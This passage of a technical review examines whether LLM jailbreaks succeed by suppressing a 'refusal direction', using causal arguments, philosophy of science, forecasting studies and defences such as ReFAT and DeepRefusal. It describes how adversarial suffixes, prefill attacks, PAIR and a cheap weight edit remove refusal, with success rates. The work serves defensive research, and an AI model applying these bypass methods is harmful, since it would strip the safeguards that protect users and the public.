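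However, if the features simply carried that signal forward, the ones an attack suppresses should write towards refusal. In Qwen3 8B, most did not. Swain and Dutta ranked ten features by how closely their output aligned with the refusal direction, and the attack had suppressed only one of the top five but all of the bottom five. The sample is small, with ten features and one kind of attack, but the result does not fit a simple chain in which suppressing features reduces output along the refusal direction.

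Kirch and colleagues' probes are a more direct challenge because they read the last prompt token, where the routes should already have met. A linear probe could in principle have learned the refusal direction and applied it to new attacks. The probes did not transfer, which suggests either that the attacks do not all lower this direction or that the probes relied on features of each attack's style that were easier to learn. *HARC* somewhat supports the first explanation because it found that PAIR prompts could succeed even when the refusal signal was high just before the reply.

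The claim that different jailbreaks converge on one mechanism is also informative only if it specifies where in the model they converge. Near the output, all successful jailbreaks that avoid an opening refusal will share at least one feature, because the model assigns a low probability to the words that begin a refusal. Convergence in the middle layers would be a more substantial finding, because it would mean that different attacks affect the same signal before the model chooses its first word.

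Kirch and colleagues' collection of 35 attacks would allow a good test of whether the attacks share a mechanism. A researcher could measure the projection onto the refusal direction for all 35, at a layer chosen in advance, and use 34 of them to find the level below which a model usually complies. If that level also separated successes from failures within the remaining attack, the attacks would appear to work through the same direction. The researcher could then use LOCA to test the causal link, making the few changes that restore refusal while holding the projection at its jailbroken value. If the model still refused, those changes would have to work through something other than the refusal direction.

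## Is low refusal activation a cause or a restatement?

Even if all 35 attacks in Kirch and colleagues' collection lowered the projection onto the refusal direction whenever they succeeded, this might not explain why they succeed. If the direction only reflects a decision the model has already made, then a low projection on a successful jailbreak shows only that the model was about to comply, which is already clear from its reply.

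### The charge of redescription

This charge has two premises. One is that researchers take the direction from a point where whether the model will refuse is nearly settled. Arditi and colleagues did take it from late in the prompt, at or near the last token, but in some models they used a layer early enough that most of the computation at that token was still to come.

Yu and colleagues ranked each layer's refusal direction against 99 random vectors by how far each moved a model from refusal towards compliance. Directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. A researcher who chose a direction only for its effect on refusal would therefore tend to choose one near the output, which is a good reason to exclude the final layers, as Arditi and colleagues did.

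The other premise is that the direction separates prompts the model refuses from prompts it accepts, as Zhao and colleagues found for activations at the last template token. They also cite Siu and colleagues, who computed a direction at that token from harmful and harmless requests, all of which the model had refused. That direction may not produce refusals effectively, which suggests that much of the usual direction's effect on refusal comes from the difference between refused and accepted prompts.

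If both premises hold, low refusal activation on a jailbroken prompt may mean only that the model is about to comply. Zhao and colleagues write that the similarity between jailbroken and harmless prompts "may simply stem from both being accepted by the model". On this reading, any suffix that worked would have lowered refusal activation to the level of the harmless instructions, whatever else it did inside the model.

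The premises establish only that refusal activation correlates with whether the model refuses. Low activation could cause the model to comply, or it could be a by-product of the decision to comply.

### The reply from intervention

A barometer falls before a storm, but holding its needle up does not prevent the storm. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward bases his account of causation on this kind of contrast. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must set X independently of its usual causes, and any effect it has on Y must come through X.

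Ablation and restoration come close to being clean tests of causation, because each sets the component along the refusal direction regardless of how the prompt changed it. Both change whether the model refuses, so the component influences refusal rather than only reflecting it.

Some other signals in language models also track harm without controlling refusal. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model, which carries information from token to token in a running state instead of using attention. A probe on the model's step size, which sets how much each token writes into that state, separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet Bosco and Srinivasan classify the step size as a signal for detecting harm rather than one that controls refusal. The direction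 their harm detector uses also detects harm well, but amplifying it does not control refusal, whereas amplifying the difference-in-means direction does.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* similarly found that, in Qwen models, a full probe could predict fairly well whether the model would refuse or comply, but no single direction from a matched comparison could steer that decision. Because a signal can predict refusal without controlling it, the successful interventions on the refusal direction provide evidence of causation that prediction alone would not.

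Arditi and colleagues describe their direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal in general. The suppression account adds a claim about particular prompts, that each jailbreak got a harmful answer because it lowered activation along this direction. Ablating the direction on plain requests shows that low activation can lead to compliance, but not that jailbreaks get compliance this way. Similarly, cutting the power stops a machine, but a machine that has stopped may have a broken belt. Only an intervention on the jailbroken prompts themselves can test the added claim, so the case for it depends heavily on how we interpret experiments that restore the activation on those prompts.

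### The missing control

Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests too, so restoration might stop jailbreaks simply by stopping the model from answering anything.

To find out, a researcher could place harmless requests in the same wrapper, meaning the text that the attack puts around a request. The researcher would raise their projection to the same harmful level and count the refusals. In this invented example, the jailbreak results are identical in both outcomes:

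| | Before restoration | After restoration, outcome A | After restoration, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in the wrapper: harmful answers | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Harmless requests in the wrapper: refusals | 4% | 90% | 6% |

In outcome A, the model refuses almost everything once the value is high, so the fall from 80% to 5% adds little to what addition had already shown. The fall is evidence against the competition account, which predicts that the jailbreak would still work after restoration. But low refusal activation could still be just a restatement of the model's failure to refuse. The direction would be behaving like the decision itself, and setting the decision to "refuse" produces a refusal whatever the prompt contains.

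In outcome B, the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones at the same high value. It must be combining the value with something else, presumably a representation of harm that the wrapper left intact. The value would then be distinct from refusal, which would answer the charge that a low value merely restates compliance. But refusal would depend on at least two signals, which would weaken the simplest version of the suppression account.

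For the control to be informative, the researcher has to raise the refusal activation of the harmless requests to the level of harmful ones. Resetting each harmless request to the value it has without the wrapper would probably change little and so guarantee few refusals. The researcher also needs to make a change of the same size in a random direction. If that also stopped the jailbreak, the jailbreak would be failing because the activations were disturbed, not because the refusal direction was restored.

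No study appears to have run exactly this control. Yu and colleagues checked their restoration on MMLU and MT-Bench, whose questions have no jailbreak wrapper. They conclude that restoration "only fixes model cautiousness to input safety at a relatively high level", which is close to what a sceptic would suspect. MMLU is also a poor test for unwanted refusals. When Yu and colleagues counted refusals on 5,700 of its questions in a separate test, their three original models refused none, and the most cautious retrained model refused 15. MT-Bench should be more sensitive, but the reported MT-Bench scores may come from ablation rather than restoration.

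For prefill attacks, Kwon's experiment in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* comes closer. It used the harmfulness direction, not the refusal direction, but it also counted refusals of harmless requests:

| Where Kwon added the vector | Harmful requests: harmfulness direction | Harmful requests: random directions | Harmless requests: harmfulness direction | Harmless requests: random directions |
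|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | 48% | 14% | 12% | 3% |
| Layer 8, at 1.5 times the strength | 33% | 16% | 0% | 4% |

At layer 12, pushing along the harmfulness direction raised refusals of harmful requests by 34 points more than pushing along random directions did, but raised refusals of harmless requests by only 9 points more. If the harmless requests carried the same forced opening, this looks more like outcome B. However, the model still didn't refuse more than half of the harmful requests, and a push strong enough to make it refuse those might also have made it refuse more harmless ones.

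Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play experiment suggests the opposite. When they reversed the effect of the fictional scenario, Gemma also refused most harmless requests, which resembles outcome A. But they did not restore the refusal direction either, so neither experiment establishes what restoring it does.

Bosco and Srinivasan added a refusal direction to models under attack. Whenever their detector flags a prompt as harmful, a "gate" adds the direction throughout the reply. In Falcon-Mamba, this cut the success rate from 98.0% to 5.0% for an attack that dictates how the reply begins. The gate adds the direction only for flagged prompts, so a low refusal rate on harmless prompts might be due to the detector and would not show how adding the direction affects them.

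Still, in one of their comparisons, the gate did no better than a rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fires. We would expect this if adding the direction mainly forces a refusal, but two defences that share a detector will also share most of its errors. Bosco and Srinivasan trained the detector on both harmful and harmless prompts in jailbreak templates so that it could not learn to respond to the template alone, a precaution that restoration experiments also need.

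### Proximate and upstream causes

Even a good result on the control would leave open how the jailbreak lowered the value. Researchers can estimate how much of a jailbreak's effect depends on the change in the refusal value:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{jailbreak}) - P(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{jailbreak, value restored})}{P(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{jailbreak}) - P(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{plain request})} .$$

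If plain requests in the invented example get harmful answers 2% of the time, the share is (80 − 5)/(80 − 2), or about 96%. This does not by itself show that the refusal direction explains 96% of the jailbreak.

But the first words of the reply might score just as high on this measure. If a researcher forced a jailbroken model to begin with its usual refusal, the model would probably keep refusing in most cases, and the share would again be high. Yet few people would accept "the model began by agreeing" as an explanation of why the jailbreak worked. A high share shows that the effect passes through a variable, and a high share is easier to get for variables closer to the output.

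Low refusal activation may be a proximate cause of compliance, one of the last steps before the reply, with different upstream causes in different attacks. Using it to explain a jailbreak would then be like listing "the heart stopped" as the cause of death on a death certificate. The heart stopping is a real cause, and restarting it sometimes saves the patient, but the phrase does not distinguish poisoning from blood loss.

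When Yu and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in Llama 3, the model often opened with a friendly or compliant sentence and then continued in a "helpful mode". This describes what tends to happen once refusal activation is low, but a fuller explanation would also cover how the words of the prompt lower it.

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver argues that a mechanistic explanation should describe the parts of a system, what they do and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. He warns about "filler terms", words such as "inhibit" or "process" that can stand in for a step nobody has yet described. "Suppress" can be a filler term too. For adversarial suffixes, researchers have partly replaced it with an account of attention moving from the request to the suffix. For some persuasion attacks, they can point to a weaker representation of harm. For many-shot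 prompts, nobody has yet shown that refusal activation falls, let alone how.

A proximate cause can still be useful. If many attacks share a late step, one measurement could detect them all and one repair might stop them. The refusal value also has an advantage over the first words of the reply, because researchers can measure it in the middle layers before the model writes anything. Whether low refusal activation does more than redescribe a jailbreak depends on what researchers can infer from it before seeing the reply.

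### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar question, whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicts it than when the theory accommodates it. A theory accommodates evidence that someone built it to fit, and predicts evidence that played no part in building it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) uses "predictivism" for the view that predicted evidence gives stronger support.

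*Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* ties prediction to what the predictor knows, so a claim about a past event can be a prediction if the predictor does not know the outcome. Old jailbreaks can therefore test the suppression account, as long as nobody used their results to adjust it.

The account initially met this standard. Arditi and colleagues chose the direction, layer and token using plain harmful and harmless requests before measuring the effect of the adversarial suffix. This procedure did not guarantee that the suffix would lower the cosine similarity with that direction, though one suffix on one model is a small test.

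Later versions of the account have more room to adjust. According to the encyclopedia, John Worrall holds that a theory has a core claim and some free parameters, and that evidence used to set a parameter supports the finished theory only if the core claim has independent support. Here the core claim is that jailbreaks succeed by lowering refusal activation. The free parameters are which direction to use, at which layer and token to measure activation, and how far activation must fall.

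A defender can respond to prefill attacks, for example, by proposing that the projection onto the refusal direction falls during the reply instead of at the end of the prompt. Karl Popper called such a defense ad hoc if it explained one difficulty and could not be tested independently. This proposal can be tested, because researchers could measure the projection throughout the reply, and finding that it stays high would count against the proposal. The defense would become ad hoc if defenders responded to every such failure by moving to another layer or token.

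Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a fault only when the method fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of the data along with the pattern. One guard is a score, due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, that estimates how well a model will predict new data:

$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version of the model}) - k ,$$

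where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose that one version of the suppression account uses a single threshold for 35 attacks, so that a model complies whenever the projection falls below it. Another version sets a separate threshold for each attack. The numbers are invented:

| Version | Log-probability of the data | Adjustable parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all attacks | −60 | 1 | −61 |
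| A separate threshold for each attack | −40 | 35 | −75 |

The second version fits the known results better but scores lower, so we should expect it to do worse on new prompts from the same attacks. It also has no threshold for a 36th attack.

Searching for a good place to measure can also turn up a difference by chance. Suppose a researcher compares successful and failed jailbreaks at 160 combinations of layer and token, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference by accident. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false result would be $1 - 0.95^{160}$, or about 99.97%. The real risk is lower because neighbouring layers carry similar signals. The philosopher Deborah Mayo counts a test as severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it, and by that standard the search is still a weak test unless the researcher confirms the result on new prompts.

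Some philosophers reject predictivism. John Maynard Keynes thought that the special value of prediction was an illusion, because people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have other reasons for it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, prefers accommodation to prediction because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument, data that a theory accommodated are less likely to have been manipulated or made up to suit it. Neither objection helps an account that can change its layer, token and threshold to fit each new attack, because such an account is too flexible whether the theory or the data came first.

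### Four tests

If low refusal activation is more than a restatement of compliance, researchers should be able to use it to answer four questions before they see the results:

1. **Which prompts will succeed?** Researchers would fix the direction, layer, token and threshold, then sort prompts from an unfamiliar attack into likely successes and failures. They would have to do better than someone who knew only the attack's average success rate.
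2. **Which new attacks exist?** The account should lead researchers to ways of lowering the value that nobody had tried. Prompts they find this way should work more often than prompts from an equally long search that ignores the direction.
3. **Which defences will work?** Keeping the value from falling should stop attacks that the designers did not use to build the defence. The model should also go on answering harmless requests in the same wrappers, or the defence may only be forcing refusals.
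4. **Where will the account fail?** Its defenders should name attacks that will succeed without lowering the value, and models in which restoring it will not bring refusal back. For prefill attacks, part of the answer follows from the order of the tokens: a defence that protects the value only at the end of the prompt should not stop them.

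## Has the account predicted new jailbreaks?

The suppression account has had some success at predicting which prompts will jailbreak a model, but it does not seem to have led anyone to a new kind of jailbreak. The best-known attack derived from it edits the model's weights rather than the prompt.

### Removing refusal from the weights

If one direction controls refusal, anyone who can edit a model's weights should be able to stop it refusing with a single small change. Arditi and colleagues drew this conclusion and made the weight edit described in the first section. On HarmBench, they also compared the edited models with existing attacks, including GCG suffixes tailored to each request:

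| Model | No attack | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt | Tailored GCG suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |

(Attack success rate. The first and last columns use the default system prompt.)

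The prediction held in the Qwen models with or without a system prompt, but in Llama 2 it held only without one. This implies that Llama 2 can avoid giving harmful answers in some way that does not depend on the refusal direction, so low activation along that direction is not always enough to make a model comply.

Llama 2's system prompt had no such effect on Qwen, so Arditi and colleagues also tried 12 different system prompts on the edited 7B models. The attack success rate averaged 30.0% for Llama 2 (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% for Qwen (standard deviation 5.9 points). They suggest that Llama 2 may respond more to system-level instructions.

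The last column is hard to reconcile with the suppression account. The edit removes the direction completely, yet the suffixes did better in all three Llama 2 models when the system prompt was in place. Tailoring gave these suffixes an advantage, but suffixes built to work across many requests and models also beat the edit on Llama 2 13B (13.0%) and 70B (15.2%). Suffixes must therefore do something that removing the direction does not. They might push the projection below zero, weaken other refusal directions, or strengthen the tendency to agree.

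The edit is also a weaker prediction than it looks, because it has the same effect as ablation and so had to work once ablation had. Arditi and colleagues made a riskier prediction earlier, when they found the direction with one set of requests and expected that removing it would stop refusals of other requests.

By November 2023, several groups had already removed refusal from open-weight models by fine-tuning them on harmful examples. The weight edit doesn't require examples of harmful answers, and it costs less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. Even so, Arditi and colleagues do not think it substantially changes the risk of releasing open models. Like ablation, the edit provides evidence about what controls refusal but not about how jailbreak prompts work.

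Bosco and Srinivasan have since extended the result across architectures. For three pairs of models, they mapped each model's refusal direction into the other and removed it there. Attack success rose much as it did when they removed the receiving model's own direction. When they mapped the direction from a Mamba model into Mistral, attack success reached 60.0%, compared with 27.0% for a random control direction. This is a more demanding prediction, because the direction came from a different model, but it again concerns changes to the model's internals.

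### Using the direction to search for prompts

Researchers have also used the refusal direction to guide automated searches for adversarial inputs. One test of the account is whether these searches find prompts that equally long, unguided searches would miss.

Ball and colleagues made this comparison on Llama 3.2 1B with 20 harmful requests. Suffixes from the ordinary search succeeded in 1.4% of attempts, and those from the best of six guided versions succeeded in 2.1%. Four of the six guided versions did better than the ordinary search and two did worse. This gives some support to a causal claim, since the searches differed only in how much they favoured moving away from refusal.

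However, in a smaller test, favouring movement in directions unrelated to refusal raised success from 1.45% to 2.65%. The improvement may therefore have little to do with refusal in particular. Both tests also produced more adversarial suffixes, a type of jailbreak researchers already knew how to find, so the refusal direction at most made a known method somewhat more productive.

### Forecasting which prompts will work

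A researcher can try to forecast an attack's success by running the prompt through the model and measuring the projection onto the refusal direction before the model writes anything. These measurements are informative for adversarial suffixes. Ball and colleagues combined the projection of the plain request, the suffix push and the orthogonal shift in one statistical model, which explained 69% of the variation in success in Qwen 2.5, 59% in Llama 2, 50% in Vicuna and 19% in Llama 3.2.

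The plain request's projection alone predicted jailbreak success poorly, and was a significant predictor only in Vicuna. Ball and colleagues also had a language model reword the requests, and predicted that versions with a higher projection would be harder to jailbreak. The correlations had the expected sign but were very weak, at −0.08 in Qwen 2.5 and −0.18 in Llama 3.2. All of these results come from one family of attack, so they do not show that projections can predict success with a different one.

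Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of that in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They gave 150 one-billion-parameter models the same kind of safety training and collected 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public collections. They calculated the refusal direction from plain harmful and harmless instructions, without using the jailbreaks. In the 12 models whose readings they studied most closely, the correlation between a prompt's projection onto that direction and the share of replies that were not refusals ranged from −0.55 to −0.78.

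A low reading along the refusal direction on an unfamiliar jailbreak is therefore a fairly good sign that the model will not refuse. Some of the correlation may only reflect that certain templates work well on every request, which one could also predict from each template's average success rate.

Trying the same prompts on another model is a simple alternative way to forecast non-refusal. Across the full set, the non-refusal rates of two models with separate pretraining runs on the same data had an average correlation of 0.81. For models pretrained on different data, it was 0.78. Another model's behaviour therefore predicted non-refusal at least as well as the best refusal reading. The comparison somewhat favours behavioural testing, because the models were the same size and had the same safety training. The refusal readings also came from layer 11, and layer 13 later proved more informative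 about differences between models.

### What the readings add

Chang and colleagues also tested whether the projection onto the refusal direction merely reflects the model's upcoming output. They converted the activation at layer 13 directly into next-token scores and calculated how strongly these favoured a refusal. This score was less closely linked than the projection to differences in which prompts broke two models (0.35 compared with 0.58). Controlling for it reduced the projection's link only to 0.53, which counts against that explanation.

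They then changed the readings. On each prompt, they set one model's projection to the level it had in a second model, relative to each model's usual range, and kept the adjustment in place throughout the reply. If the projection helps decide which jailbreaks work, the first model should start to fail on the same prompts as the second. They measured how much of the difference this removed:

$$\text{closure} = \frac{r(M', O) - r(M, O)}{r(M, T) - r(M, O)} .$$

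Here $r$ is the correlation between two models' non-refusal rates, $M$ is the original model, $M'$ is the same model with the changed readings, and $O$ is the model those readings came from. $T$ is a near-copy of $M$, with the same pretraining but a different order of safety-training examples. If the change raises the correlation with $O$ from 0.82 to 0.90, and the correlation between $M$ and $T$ is 0.98, the closure is $(0.90 - 0.82)/(0.98 - 0.82)$, or 50%.

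The intervention actually closed 48% of the gap between models over the first three pairs and 50% over nine more. When Chang and colleagues assigned the readings to the wrong prompts, the models became less alike than before. The average non-refusal rate barely changed in the main experiment, so the intervention altered which jailbreaks a model refused rather than simply making it refuse more often.

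This is strong evidence that the projection affects the outcome of particular jailbreaks, though about half of the difference between the models remained. The evidence also concerns refusals rather than harmful answers, and the judge missed many refusals. The judge put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, while an audit against human labels suggested 27.8%.

This kind of forecast fails for some attacks. The PAIR prompts in *HARC*, for example, succeeded despite high refusal activation, and Kirch and colleagues' probes transferred unreliably to new attacks. For prefill attacks, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* compared readings from the first four generated tokens on 70 requests. The best single direction separated refusals from answers with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance, and a probe that used the whole activation scored 0.85. Even 0.73 probably overstates how well the direction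 predicts refusal, because it was the highest score among 116 combinations of layer and token and was measured after the reply had begun.

### Testing behaviour instead

Developers can predict which models are vulnerable to jailbreaks without looking at activations. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared models by the content of their answers to a small sample of prompts. They predicted a new model's attack success rate from its own rate on the sample and the rates of models that answered similarly.

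With 50 prompts instead of 2,622, this method identified the most vulnerable quarter of 79 models with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.25. With larger samples, counting the successful attacks did about as well. The method also works on proprietary models, whose refusal directions outsiders cannot measure. But it does not predict which prompts will succeed, so it is an alternative to refusal readings only for judging whole models.

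Behavioural results also have limits. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of models pretrained separately on the same data, and the most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on the other in only 27% of pairs. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks just by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. A comparison of the two kinds of forecast would have to fix the judge and the number of attempts beforehand and use attacks new to both. No study appears to have made such a comparison.

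### Which came first, the attack or the explanation?

If the account could generate new attacks, we would expect at least one kind of jailbreak to appear in a paper about the refusal direction before anyone had seen it work. The dates run the other way:

| Kind of jailbreak | Known by | Explanation from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten role-play templates | July 2023 | 2024, Yu and colleagues |
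| Adversarial suffixes | July 2023 | 2024, Arditi and colleagues |
| Rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | October 2023 | 2024, Yu and colleagues |
| Many-shot prompts | 2024 | 2026, Chen and colleagues, without measuring the refusal direction |

Later mechanistic studies have mostly taken their attacks from existing work too. Kirch and colleagues assembled their 35 methods from earlier papers, and *HARC* explained three attacks that were already in use. Wollschläger and colleagues designed adversarial suffixes to weaken an additional refusal direction, which was a new target for an existing type of attack.

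An older account, based only on behaviour, was more useful for generating attacks. In July 2023, before anyone had described the refusal direction, Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They had constructed most of these methods from their two principles, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. An attacker could use these principles to decide what sort of prompt to write. Four of the attacks came from a website where users shared jailbreaks, so not all of them were predictions.

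The comparison is a little unfair to the suppression account. Most of the main kinds of jailbreak were already public by 2024, which left fewer to discover, and researchers who find a new one may choose not to publish it. The account could also be correct even if it only explains jailbreaks that were found before it was proposed.

Still, the dates reflect a gap in the account. It predicts that a prompt will tend to work if it lowers refusal activation, but not which words will lower it. Researchers therefore have to find prompts by trial and error or automated search, and can use the refusal direction only to guide the search or to measure the prompts they find.

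## Has the account produced better defences?

If jailbreaks succeed by weakening the refusal signal, a developer can defend against them by removing that signal during training and teaching the model to refuse without it. The developer does not need to know which words weaken the signal. Yu and colleagues used this approach in a training method called refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT).

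### Training a model to refuse without the direction

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a model while training it so that it learns to resist. Finding the attacks takes the most computation. A method called R2D2 searches for new adversarial suffixes throughout training. Two other methods need less computation and alter the model's internal values instead of its prompt. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) changes the vectors that represent the input tokens, and latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the residual stream. Both still have to search for the change that most encourages a harmful answer. None of the three methods uses a refusal direction.

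ReFAT replaces the search with a subtraction. Every four training steps, it takes 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests from the training data and computes a new difference-in-means vector for each layer, because training keeps changing the model's activations. It removes the refusal direction from harmful requests about half of the time and trains the model to refuse either way. For a harmful request $x$ with the refusal $y$ as the correct reply, the average training loss is

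$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log P(y \mid x,\ \text{direction removed}) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log P(y \mid x).$$

On harmless requests, the model learns to give helpful replies with its activations unchanged. After training, it runs normally, with nothing removed.

In the two-dimensional example, removing the direction moves the harmful request from (3.8, 1.5) to (0, 1.5), while a harmless request is at (0.2, 0.9). The first coordinate no longer separates the two requests, so the model has to base its refusal on the second. ReFAT trains the model to use whatever differences remain.

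ReFAT does not train on jailbreak prompts, so its results on jailbreaks are a fair test of whether protection against ablation carries over to them. Yu and colleagues compared it with the other methods on Llama 3 8B:

| Training | Adversarial suffixes | Rewriting (PAIR) | Direct ablation | Forward / backward passes per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | – |
| Ordinary refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 1 / 1 |
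| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 9.06% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 1.5 / 1 |

(Attack success rate, averaged over three judges. A forward pass runs the model, and a backward pass works out how to change it.)

Ordinary refusal training, which used the same data as ReFAT but never removed the direction, barely changed the attack success rates, while ReFAT more than halved them. The gap was also large in the other two models. Suffixes succeeded 57.5% of the time on Mistral 7B after refusal training and 16.6% after ReFAT. On Gemma 7B, the rates were 54.7% and 11.6%. Removing the direction during training clearly matters, but Yu and colleagues do not report a version that removes a random direction, so part of the benefit could come from disturbing the activations in any way.

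ReFAT's advantage over CAT and LAT is smaller. Both did slightly better than ReFAT against suffixes on Llama 3. ReFAT did better against rewriting, where it also beat CAT on Mistral (21.8% compared with 45.7%) and Gemma (8.75% compared with 14.8%). Its clearest gains are in compute and in resistance to ablation. It needs 2.5 passes per update, about a ninth of the 22 that CAT and LAT need. Its resistance to ablation is less surprising, because ReFAT trains on nearly the same intervention, and it matters little against an attacker who can only type prompts.

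The comparison favours ReFAT in two ways. Yu and colleagues tried several settings for their own method but used the published defaults for CAT and R2D2, after finding that small changes often made those methods much worse. They also tested LAT only on a model its developers had already released, which was trained on different data.

ReFAT had few side effects in these tests. Llama 3's MT-Bench score fell from 7.24 to 6.98, and the model answered 97.6% of harmless XSTest requests, up from 97.2% before training. XSTest requests have no jailbreak wrapper, though, so the XSTest result does not show whether the model would still answer a harmless request inside one.

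### How close is ablation to the worst case?

Yu and colleagues justify the subtraction by arguing that ablating the refusal direction approximates the worst disturbance an attacker could make to the activations. Their evidence is the comparison with 99 random vectors, in which refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top.

Outranking 99 random vectors is easy in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose that one direction in Llama 3 8B is the most effective at turning refusal into compliance, and that adding any other vector of the same length works in proportion to its cosine similarity with that direction. With 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, and the best of 99 would reach only about 0.04. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.1 would almost always rank first, yet it would have only a tenth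 of the worst possible effect. The comparison confirms that the refusal direction matters more than a random one, but it doesn't rule out much worse disturbances. A stronger test would compare the refusal direction with the disturbances that CAT and LAT find by searching.

Some of ReFAT's failures involve changes that its training did not cover. Yu and colleagues show suffixes that still worked on the trained Llama 3 by leading it to answer in Italian or in very informal English. They had computed the refusal direction from ordinary instructions, and they suggest using a wider range of languages and styles. They give only a few examples, so it is unclear how many of the remaining successful attacks this explains.

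The trained model also behaved differently under ablation. In Yu and colleagues' examples, it began in the same friendly tone as the original Llama 3, but then declined or explained why the request was harmful. ReFAT had apparently taught it to refuse even after it had started to sound compliant.

### Combining ablation with harmful openings

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, combined ablation with training on replies that have already begun to comply. Their method, DeepRefusal, computes one refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed. At each training step, it selects each layer with probability $p$, and then each token within a selected layer with the same probability. If $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are 1 when the method selects layer $l$ and token $t$, and 0 otherwise, the activation becomes

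$$x' = x - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x .$$

With $p$ = 0.5, this removes the direction at about a quarter of all combinations of layer and token. The pattern changes constantly, so the model cannot rely on finding the direction at any particular layer and token. To prepare the model for prefill attacks, some training examples also start with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply, after which the model has to refuse.

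Xie and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately on Llama 3 8B:

| Training | CodeAttack | Adversarial suffixes | Direct ablation | Prefill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 58.8% | 62% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| With harmful openings | 46.7% | 50% | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| With ablation | 5.2% | 50% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| With both | 0.2% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Ablating the refusal direction during training made the model resist CodeAttack but did not protect it against prefill attacks. This is consistent with the evidence that forcing the opening of a response can override refusal without weakening the refusal signal at the end of the prompt.

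The suffix results are harder for the suppression account to explain. Suffixes are the jailbreaks with the best evidence of suppression, so a model that can refuse without the direction should resist them. Ablation alone reduced their success rate only from 62% to 50%, no better than training on harmful openings alone. Even that drop may not mean much, because results varied by several points between repeated suffix searches. Combining the two methods reduced the rate to 2%. One possible reason is that suffixes can succeed either by weakening refusal or by strengthening a compliant opening, so a defence has to block both.

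The protection made Llama 3 refuse more harmless requests. Xie and colleagues tested it on 200 harmless requests that look harmful. With harmful openings but no ablation, it refused 20.0% of them, rising to 28.5% at $p$ = 0.5 and 49.5% at $p$ = 1. Over the same three settings, the success rate of suffixes fell from 50% to 2% and then 0%. Greater caution does not explain all of this drop, because the model with only ordinary refusal training refused 39.5% of the harmless requests and was still the most vulnerable to suffixes. DeepRefusal also lowered Llama 3's MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 5.94.

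Results on other models were less consistent. After DeepRefusal training, CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral 7B, and direct ablation 36.9% of the time on Llama 2 7B. On Llama 3, the training reduced the success rate of harmful requests in Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam from 20–29% to less than 1%. That test used translated requests, not suffixes that pull an English conversation into another language.

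Xie and colleagues also tested a version of DeepRefusal that differed only in recomputing the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does. Direct ablation still succeeded 75.8% of the time, and prefill attacks 76.2%. They found that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. This raises doubts about a central part of ReFAT, although they did not test ReFAT itself.

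### Several independent ways to refuse

A model trained to keep refusing when it loses one direction may come to depend on another. Coalson and Hong (2026) tried to prevent this in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. A fail-closed safety system blocks by default when part of it breaks. They argue that most chat models do the opposite, because losing one direction is enough to stop refusal even when others exist.

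Their method repeats three steps for ten rounds:

1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, and add it to a list.
2. Remove every direction on the list from the activations of harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse under these conditions, while keeping its replies to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

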